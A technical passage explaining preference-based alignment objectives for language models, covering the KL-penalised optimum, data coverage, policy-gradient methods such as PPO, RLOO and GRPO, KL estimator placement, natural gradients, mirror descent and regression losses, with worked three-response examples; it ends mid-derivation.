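# Regression and policy-gradient objectives for aligning language models with preferences

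## The alignment objective and the policy that maximises it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous corpus. It then continues documents fluently but follows instructions unreliably, so they train it further on signals about which responses people want. This further training is called alignment, in the narrow technical sense of the word.

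Developers choose between two main kinds of objective. Policy-gradient objectives raise the probability of responses that score well and penalise drift from a starting model. Regression objectives fit the model's log-probabilities to rewards or recorded preferences, usually by least squares. Although they look quite different in code, both usually derive from the same formula, which in theory has an exact solution. They differ in how training reaches that solution and in the conditions under which it does.

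### From comparisons to a reward

A model produces its answer token by token. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, accordingly write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The product lets theorists ignore individual tokens and treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over complete responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. In each episode, the policy receives one prompt, produces one response and gets one reward. Theorists call this setup a contextual bandit. It suits single answers well, but conversations and agents that receive tool results midway need a richer framework.

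A program can compute the reward for a sum by checking the answer, but no program can check tact, so the reward for tact has to come from human judgment. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Each comparison yields a preference pair: a prompt, the response the judge preferred and the response the judge rejected.

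To turn pairs into numbers, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the logistic formula, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. To derive the formula, suppose a judge perceives each response's reward plus some random error, and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the logistic formula follows exactly. The random error allows for disagreement between judges. *Training language models to follow instructions with human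 feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore determine the reward's absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by convention, shifting their rewards so that answers written by labellers scored zero on average.

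The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model r, a network that scores a response y to a prompt x, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over pairs of responses, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version for language models, in which people picked the best of four responses. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Before these two stages, they also fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations. On their test prompts, labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original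 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The penalised objective and its solution

A reward model has only seen certain kinds of response, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will find responses on which the score is wrong. The second stage therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The objective is

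J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, E[log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL weight β sets the price of moving; some papers write τ or 1/η for it.

If the policy may be any distribution at all for each prompt, each prompt is a separate problem, so fix one and drop x. Both terms fit under a single average:

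J_β(π) = E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β · E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is positive, but over all responses it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, the normalising constant, and divide by it:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),  π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now π* is a proper distribution, and substituting Z · π*(y) back into the objective gives

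J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on the policy π. It is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximiser and the maximum value is β log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives these steps in an appendix and cites earlier literature for the result.

The last equation holds for every policy π, so the penalised score of π is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*) below the best possible. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) extends the identity to multi-step problems with randomness between actions.

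Taking logarithms of the solution gives a second useful form:

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z.

At the optimum, the log-ratio equals the rescaled reward minus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Regression objectives and direct preference methods, such as Rafailov and colleagues' DPO, start from this equation. Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly that of Meta's Llama 3, there are about 10⁵¹ responses of just ten tokens. The undetermined f(x) from the Bradley–Terry model cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and every term of Z by exp(f(x)/β).

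A case with three responses is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Reference policy π_ref | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| π_ref · exp(r) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 | Z ≈ 2.793 |
| Optimal policy π* | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1 |
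| Log-ratio, r − log Z | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 | |

Here log Z ≈ 1.027. The reference policy has a mean reward of 0.7 and no KL penalty, so its penalised score is also 0.7. The optimal policy has a mean reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.323, so its penalised score is 1.027, which equals β log Z as expected.

The optimal policy still gives A, the worst response, 18% of the time. A policy that always answered C would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.609, so its net score would be 0.391, lower than the unchanged model's. Reducing β weakens the penalty and raises the optimal policy's probability of answering C to 0.80 at β = 0.5 and above 0.999 at β = 0.1.

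The derivation does not require π_ref to be the original model. In their lecture notes *RL via Regressing Relative Rewards*, Sun and Aggarwal (2025) apply the same formula with the latest policy as the reference. Two exact rounds at β = 1 multiply the initial π_ref by exp(r) twice, which gives the same policy as one exact round at β = 0.5.

The derivation makes a strong assumption, that the policy can be any distribution. A real policy is a network with a fixed architecture, which may be unable to express π*. Theorists usually assume realisability, meaning that the class of available policies contains π*. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a case in which this holds. If each policy in the class multiplies π_ref by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, the true reward is a weighted sum of the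 same features, and the class allows the weights π* needs, then π* belongs to the class. Training a policy from this class resembles freezing a network and training only its last layer.

Realisability fails in some simple cases. Suppose the model could only represent policies that keep the probabilities of B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. Its best policy would be about (0.198, 0.481, 0.321), with a penalised score of 0.927 instead of 1.027. More data or longer training would not recover the difference.

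### Where the responses come from, and what they cover

Because Z is infeasible to compute, training uses sampled responses, and their source matters. The policy that generated them is called the behaviour policy, μ. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) follows the usual distinction, in which data are on-policy if μ is the policy being trained and off-policy if they come from an older model, a different model or human writers. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) explicitly allows μ to differ from the reference policy as well.

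In practice, training data are often close to on-policy but not exactly so. Large training runs often generate responses on one set of machines while another set keeps updating the model, so a batch that no update has used yet can still come from an older version of the model. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) therefore separates policy lag, the age of the behaviour policy counted in updates, from policy drift, how far the model's token probabilities have moved since. A mismatch remains even if the run waits for every update to finish. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generation software and training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, because their numerical precision and batching differ.

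Off-policy data can work well if they include the responses that the target policy is likely to generate. Coverage measures whether they do, and theoretical work often uses two versions of it.

One measure of how well the data cover the target policy is the maximum of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) over prompts and responses. With μ = π_ref, as in Foster and colleagues, the three-response example gives 0.529/0.2 ≈ 2.65. Informally, this is roughly how many responses one must draw from μ to get a good one. If the data came from a policy that produced C only 1% of the time, the ratio would be about 53, and if that policy never produced C, the ratio would be infinite.

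Results differ in which policies they require the data to cover. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) contrasts single-policy coverage, which concerns only the optimal policy, with uniform coverage, which concerns every policy the learner might consider. In the example, the uniform figure is 5 because the learner might consider always answering C. Over real response spaces, the gap between the two can be very large, so a guarantee that needs uniform coverage is weaker. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the largest ratio with its average under the target policy (1.75 in the example), which is less sensitive to rare responses.

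The other version leaves out the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the average over prompts of 1/π(optimal responses), where optimal responses are those with the highest reward. For the reference policy in the example, this is 1/0.2 = 5, the expected number of draws until C appears, so a smaller number means better coverage. Response coverage also measures how well plain resampling can work. If we draw N responses and keep the best, the chance of missing C is 0.8^N, or about 11% for ten draws. Hard prompts dominate the average. If a model finds an optimal response half the time on 99 prompts and once in 10,000 tries on the hundredth, its response coverage is about 102.

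The two measures are related. When the data come from π_ref, the largest ratio on a given prompt is at most 1/π_ref(optimal responses), because Z is at least π_ref(optimal responses) · exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. As β shrinks, the ratio in the example rises from 2.65 towards this upper bound, which is 5. A strong penalty keeps the target close to the reference, which makes the target easy to cover.

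### Four meanings of "converges"

Convergence has been proved for both regression and policy-gradient methods, but the word does not mean the same thing in every proof. In the weakest sense, it means that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the parameters stop moving. A policy near such a point can still earn little reward. Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and its mean reward is 0.003 out of a possible 2. If the model has one adjustable score per response, no slope of the mean reward exceeds 0.003 in size, because each slope includes that response's probability as a factor. Training would therefore appear to have finished. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite a bound showing that the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times the size of the gradient times the largest ratio of a response's probability under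 an optimal policy to its probability under the current one. A small gradient therefore guarantees a small shortfall only if the current policy has good coverage, meaning that this ratio is also small. In the example, the ratio is 1,000.

A stronger claim is that training reaches π*, the maximiser of the penalised objective. Foster and colleagues measure progress towards π* by the gap J_β(π*) − J_β(π), which equals β · KL(π ‖ π*) by the identity derived above. For a fixed β, a policy therefore scores closer to the maximum exactly when its KL divergence from π* is smaller.

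But in the example, π* has a mean reward of only 1.35 out of 2. A user of the model may care about reward and see the penalty only as a training aid, and would then want the policy's mean reward to be within some small ε of the maximum. The reference policy restricted to optimal responses gets the maximum reward, with a penalty of β log(1/π_ref(optimal responses)). Since π* does at least as well on reward minus penalty, its reward falls short of the maximum by no more than that amount. Averaged over prompts, the shortfall is at most β log C, where C is the reference policy's response coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues give the same bound for one exact update. In the example, the bound is 1.61 and the actual gap is 0.65. Getting within ε therefore requires either a β of about ε/log C or repeated rounds with a new reference.

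All three claims concern whatever reward the training uses, so none of them guarantees the policy that people actually prefer. A learned reward is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong on responses that the comparisons did not cover. Suppose the reward model's score of 2 for C is a mistake and its true value is −1. The true mean reward is then 0.1 for the reference policy and −0.24 for the "optimal" policy. A better optimiser would only reach this worse policy sooner. Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined. Huang, Zhan and colleagues attribute over-optimisation partly to the algorithm. In their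 analysis, the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it, and a different penalty makes better use of the same data.

Unlimited comparisons would not close the gap either if people want different things. Suppose 70% of users prefer one response to another by 2 units of reward, and the other 30% have the opposite preference by 6 units. The second response is better on average, by 0.4 units. Yet the first wins about 62% of comparisons, because the logistic curve flattens out and the strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the win rate. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the pooled comparisons therefore ranks the first response higher, and more data makes that ranking more certain.

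Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this failure as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, in the limit of infinitely many comparisons. Let s be how sharply each user's choices follow that user's utilities. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about s/2. RLHF's ratio can be about twice that even without a limit on KL divergence, and with a limit, its worst case grows exponentially in s. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so a typical population may fare much better. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting and has the same bounds, so replacing the reward model and reinforcement learning with direct training on preference pairs does not fix this failure.

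## How policy-gradient, natural-gradient and mirror-descent methods work

The normalising constant Z is infeasible to compute, so developers approach π* in small steps, each meant to raise J_β. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure the size of a step. Plain policy gradients limit the change in the parameters. Natural gradients limit the change in the policy, measured by an approximation to the KL divergence, and mirror descent uses the exact KL divergence.

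### The gradient of the penalised objective

Write θ for the model's parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, and fix one prompt as before. The objective J_β is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

f(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

A change in θ affects this average in two ways. It changes how often each response appears, and it changes f itself, because f contains π. The product rule, combined with the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), gives one term for each effect:

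∇E_π[f(y)] = E_π[f(y) ∇log π(y)] + E_π[∇f(y)].

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, use this two-term rule to derive gradients for several kinds of penalty. Here neither the reward nor π_ref depends on θ, so ∇f(y) = −β ∇log π(y). The average of ∇log π(y) is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

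Only the first term survives:

∇J_β = E_π[(r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) · ∇log π(y)].

A program can therefore sample a response, compute the bracket as an ordinary number, and move the parameters along ∇log π(y) in proportion to that number. The penalty is subtracted from the reward. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as under the reference policy has its reward reduced by 0.1 · log 20 ≈ 0.3, and a response that has become less likely has its reward increased.

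This recipe is REINFORCE with a KL penalty. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the name REINFORCE for a family of updates that also subtract a baseline b from the reward. Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled response, because the term it adds, −b · E_π[∇log π(y)], is zero by the calculation above.

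A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can reduce the variance of its estimate. In the three-response example, suppose the model has one adjustable score θ_y, called a logit, for each response, with π(y) = exp(θ_y)/Σ exp(θ). Then ∇log π(y) has the entry 1 − π(y) for the sampled response and −π(y′) for every other response y′. At the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and no baseline, sampling A causes no update, although A is the worst response. With the mean reward of 0.7 as the baseline, sampling A lowers its logit. The variance of a one-sample gradient estimate, summed over the three logits, falls from 0.82 to 0.25.

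The choice of baseline matters more when the rewards are defined only up to an added constant, as rewards learned from comparisons are. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the expected gradient unchanged, but without a baseline it would raise the variance to about 75. Subtracting the policy's mean reward cancels the constant and leaves the advantage, which measures how much better a response is than the policy's average.

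A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Usually, each token receives its own share of the penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A token cannot affect the text before it, so its update can ignore the penalties on earlier tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, note that ignoring these penalties removes almost half of the terms in the gradient estimate without biasing it.

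### What RLOO, GRPO and PPO add

A policy's mean reward on a prompt is unknown, so practical algorithms estimate it. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) draws K responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other K − 1 as each response's baseline. This baseline does not depend on the response it is subtracted from, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. If four responses earn 0, 0, 1 and 2, the best one has a baseline of 1/3 and an estimated advantage of 1.67.

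Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself. Although this baseline depends on the response, it changes only the size of the step, because the result is always (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out advantage (1.25 in this case). The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the objective. With pass/fail rewards, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

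Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the responses come from an older policy π_old. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, corrects for this with an importance weight, w(y) = π(y)/π_old(y), usually computed token by token. A response that has become twice as likely since the model generated it counts twice. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and PPO limits them by maximising

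min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the estimated advantage and clip forces w into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the model generated it. A response with a negative advantage stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

Clipping does not keep the new policy close to the old one. A clipped response contributes no gradient, and because all responses share the same parameters, updates for other responses can move its probability further from its old value. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and adds that clipping wastes samples and applies the same fixed range to every response. In the analysis by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, clipping limits the statistical error from large importance weights but does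 not directly improve the optimisation.

A variant of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty. *KLip-PPO* (2026) derives this variant's gradient and finds that every sample still contributes to it. The penalty raises a sample's effective advantage from A to A + β/w, where β is the penalty coefficient and w is the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The increase is therefore largest for samples whose probability has fallen by the largest factor.

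PPO usually gets its baselines from a critic, an additional network trained to predict reward. Gao and colleagues point out that this means keeping four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. RLOO and GRPO drop the critic, though GRPO keeps PPO's importance weights and clipping.

### Where the penalty goes

In the derivation above, the log-ratio enters the reward as a plain number. GRPO popularised subtracting an estimate f of the KL divergence in the loss instead, and computing its gradient by automatic differentiation. Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling of responses, so it returns E_π[∇f] and omits E_π[f ∇log π].

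For the plain log-ratio, the omitted part is the whole gradient. The remaining term, ∇log π(y), averages to zero, so the intended penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. In small simulations by Tang and Munos, a policy trained this way to minimise its KL divergence from a target drifted further from it.

GRPO uses another estimate, known as k3 (the plain log-ratio is k1):

k3(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1.

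The average of π_ref(y)/π(y) under π is 1, so k3 has the same average as the log-ratio. It is also never negative and usually less noisy. Yet differentiating it gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. That divergence also reaches zero at the reference policy, so the penalty does hold the model back, but together with a reward it leads to a different optimum:

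π_rev(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with β = 1, π_rev is about (0.212, 0.222, 0.566), not far from the intended (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Its penalised score is 1.014, against a maximum of 1.027. The two targets separate when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, π_rev still gives the worst response, A, a probability of 2.5%, while π* gives it about five in a billion. Whether the extra probability on A is harmful depends on how far one trusts the reward, but it is not what the stated objective asks for.

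In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems. The gradients in the table treat a whole response as a single choice.

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
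| k3 | Reward | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Stable |

A plausible explanation for the collapse with k3 in the reward is that the two divergences are almost equal close to the reference policy, so their gradients nearly cancel and do little to keep the policy near the reference. Shah and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of this combination.

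Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward scored higher throughout. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Results from two models of similar size trained on one dataset are not enough to establish how large the advantage would be for other models or datasets. None of the four combinations has a correct gradient when the responses come from an older policy. The same two choices still remained stable in the asynchronous runs, even in cases where training without any penalty did not.

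There are several ways to correct the gradient. Adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the two-term rule. Zhang and colleagues multiply k3 by the importance weight w, which GRPO leaves out of its penalty. The weight corrects for old data, but it also matters on fresh data, where w equals 1, because its derivative there is ∇log π(y), the missing term. Tang and Munos point to half the squared log-ratio, a biased estimate of the divergence whose derivative, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · ∇log π(y), is exactly correct on average.

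A penalty computed token by token in the loss leaves out how each token changes the text that follows, so even a correct gradient at every token gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives a less noisy, unbiased estimate by using the KL divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position instead of the sampled token's log-ratio.

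### From the plain gradient to the natural gradient

Even a perfectly computed gradient depends on how the model happens to represent its policy. In the example with three logits, the gradient of J_β is

∂J_β/∂θ_y = π(y) · (f(y) − E_π[f]).

Training starts at the reference policy, where every log-ratio is zero and f equals the reward. The gradient is 0.5 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.35 for A, 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09 for B and 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26 for C. One step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits and produces the policy (0.375, 0.349, 0.276). The penalised score rises from 0.7 to 0.867, roughly halfway to the maximum.

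A longer step would not reach π*. Relative to A's logit, C's must rise by 2 and B's by 1. The plain gradient produces these increases in the ratio 0.61 to 0.44, so no single step size gives both. The factor π(y) slows the change in C's logit because C is rare, even though C is the best response.

Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring steps by their effect on the policy. A plain gradient step of size α maximises a straight-line approximation to the objective minus a charge of |d|²/(2α) for moving the parameters by d. The charge treats all parameters alike, even if one of them barely affects the policy and another transforms it. Kakade replaced the ordinary squared length with one based on the Fisher matrix,

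F = E_π[∇log π(y) ∇log π(y)ᵀ],

which records how strongly each combination of parameters changes the log-probabilities.

Kakade justified this choice by a known property of the Fisher matrix: the distances it gives between nearby policies do not depend on how one parameterises them. One can reach the same answer from the KL penalty. Let d be a small change in the parameters and expand KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ+d) in powers of d:

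- The constant term is KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ) = 0.
- The coefficient of the linear term is −E_π[∇log π(y)], which is zero, as shown earlier.
- The matrix in the quadratic term is −E_π[∇²log π(y)]. Differentiating E_π[∇log π(y)] = 0 once more gives E_π[∇log π(y) ∇log π(y)ᵀ] + E_π[∇²log π(y)] = 0, so this matrix is F.

Hence KL ≈ ½ dᵀF d, as *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) also derives. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that swapping the two policies in the divergence gives the same approximation. For the plain step in the example above, the true divergence and the approximation are both about 0.034.

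Now let g be the gradient of the mean reward at the current policy, and choose d to maximise the approximate gain minus the approximate penalty:

gᵀd − (β/2) dᵀF d.

The derivative is g − βF d. Setting it to zero gives

d = (1/β) F⁻¹ g,

a step of size η = 1/β along F⁻¹g, the natural gradient. Kakade also showed that the same vector solves a least-squares problem, which is one of the links between policy gradients and regression.

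For a policy with one logit per response, the Fisher matrix has a simple form. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, derive it as a matrix with π(y)(1 − π(y)) on the diagonal and −π(y)π(y′) elsewhere. At the reference policy in the example,

F = [0.25, −0.15, −0.10; −0.15, 0.21, −0.06; −0.10, −0.06, 0.16],

with semicolons separating the rows. Each row sums to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. F therefore has no ordinary inverse, and a pseudo-inverse, which ignores that one direction, takes its place. Multiplying F by the reward vector (0, 1, 2) gives (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26), the plain gradient. Undoing the multiplication returns the rewards, shifted to sum to zero: (−1, 0, 1).

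| | A | B | C | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.700 |
| Plain gradient | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 | |
| Policy after a plain step of size 1 | 0.375 | 0.349 | 0.276 | 0.867 |
| Natural gradient | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Policy after a natural step of size 1/β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.027 |

One natural-gradient step of size 1/β reaches π* exactly, because it adds r(y)/β to each logit, up to a shared constant, as the formula for π* requires. The approximations behind the step predict a score of 1.005 instead of the true 1.027, but their maximum is still at π*. The step is exact because F turns rewards into the plain gradient at every policy, whatever its entries are. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* instead attributes the exact agreement to F being constant for such policies, but the top-left entry of F falls from 0.25 to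 0.147 over this step.

The plain and natural steps differ more when good responses are rare. If the reference policy were (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), a plain step of size 1 would raise the odds of C against A by about 0.5%. The natural step would multiply them by e² ≈ 7.4, as it does from the original starting point.

In one of Kakade's experiments, the natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner than the plain gradient, although the agent earned more reward under the plain gradient at the very start. The agent moved between two states, earning 1 for staying in the first, 2 for staying in the second and nothing for switching. It initially spent 20% of its time in the second state. Under the plain gradient, this share fell as low as one in ten million before the policy improved, because rarely visited states contribute little to the gradient.

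These calculations use exact gradients, which require the reward of every possible response. When the natural gradient is estimated from samples, each observed reward has to be divided by the probability of its response, as the formula in Wang and colleagues shows. If C has a probability of 0.001, a single draw of C would contribute 2/0.001 = 2,000 to the estimate for its logit, and draws of other responses would contribute nothing. The estimates are correct on average, but any single one is nearly useless. The method therefore still has to find good responses, even though π(y) no longer appears in the exact gradient.

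The size of the matrix F is also a practical obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Gao and colleagues conclude that the natural gradient does not scale to modern generative models, even with techniques that avoid writing out F in full. They describe PPO as an attempt to get similar behaviour with less computation by directly limiting changes in probability.

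### Mirror descent

Mirror descent keeps the KL penalty as it is and does not approximate it. At round t, it chooses

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximises E_π[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

This is the original penalised problem with π_t as the reference policy and β = 1/η, so its solution has the same form as π*:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η r(y)) / Z_t.

Each round of mirror descent multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(η r(y)) and rescales. This adds η r(y) to each logit, as does a natural-gradient step on the mean reward when the logits are the parameters. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) classifies the natural gradient for such policies as a special case of mirror descent. For a neural network, a step along the natural-gradient direction F⁻¹g only approximates the multiplication, because log-probabilities are not linear in the weights.

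An exact round guarantees two things that clipping does not. First, the mean reward never falls. Keeping π_t would incur no penalty, so for π_{t+1} to be the maximiser, it must raise the mean reward by at least its penalty, KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η. In the example, the reward rises by 0.65 and the penalty is 0.323. Second, the change in the policy is bounded. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then log Z_t lies between 0 and ηR, so no response's log-probability changes by more than ηR in one round.

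The long-run behaviour depends on whether the reference stays fixed. If it does, natural-gradient steps on J_β move the policy toward π*. Wang and colleagues show that a step of size α multiplies the remaining distance in the logits by 1 − αβ, so a step of size 1/β reaches π* immediately and a step half that size covers half the distance. A step larger than 2/β overshoots and leaves the policy further from π* than before. Mirror descent as written above resets the reference every round, so it doesn't stop at π* and the best responses gradually take all the probability.

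Several exact rounds with resets give the same policy as one round with a lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found in experiments that both reach similar scores on the reward model, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The formula gives both procedures the same final policy, so the difference must come from the path that approximate training takes.

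Real training cannot carry out an exact round because Z_t is as hard to compute as Z. One approximation is to take a limited number of policy-gradient steps on each round's objective before resetting the reference. Another, proposed by Gao and colleagues, is to fit the log-ratios between the new and old policies to the rewards by least squares.

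## How squared-loss objectives are built and how they handle the normalising constant

A least-squares fit of log-ratios to rewards starts from the log form of the optimal policy, which holds for every response separately. Multiplied by β, it reads

β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z.

A regression objective puts the policy in training in place of π*, squares the difference between the two sides, and averages it over responses from a behaviour policy μ. Writing ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the loss is

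L(π) = E_μ[(β ℓ(y) − r(y) + β log Z)²].

The loss is zero at π*. If μ gives every response nonzero probability, the loss is positive at every other policy, so minimising L and maximising J_β give the same policy. As before, π_ref can be the starting model or the latest policy.

The equation holds for any response, regardless of its source, so old data need no importance weights. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, give this as the main argument for their method, SPO, which learns from arbitrary online and offline responses. The loss also has no separate KL penalty because, as Huang and colleagues note, the reference policy inside the log-ratio already provides the regularisation.

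A program can compute everything in L except β log Z. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it depends only on how their rewards are distributed. Sampling can therefore estimate Z in principle, but the exponential gives rare high rewards enormous weight. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, the average depends mostly on responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in 10²³ scores that high. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

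### What a wrong constant does

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* that changing the constant in a regression loss changes the policy that minimises the loss, whereas a policy-gradient baseline can be chosen freely.

If a number b replaces β log Z, zero residuals would give each response probability π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − b)/β), and these probabilities would sum to Z · exp(−b/β). That sum is one only if b = β log Z. For any other b, some error remains, and the best policy depends on how the loss spreads it over the responses. The best policy then also depends on μ, because frequently sampled responses count for more.

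When the responses come from the reference policy, the effect of b has a simple form. The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, and the average log-ratio under π_ref is −KL(π_ref ‖ π). The loss is therefore

L_b(π) = Var[β ℓ(y) − r(y)] + (β KL(π_ref ‖ π) − (b − r̄))²,

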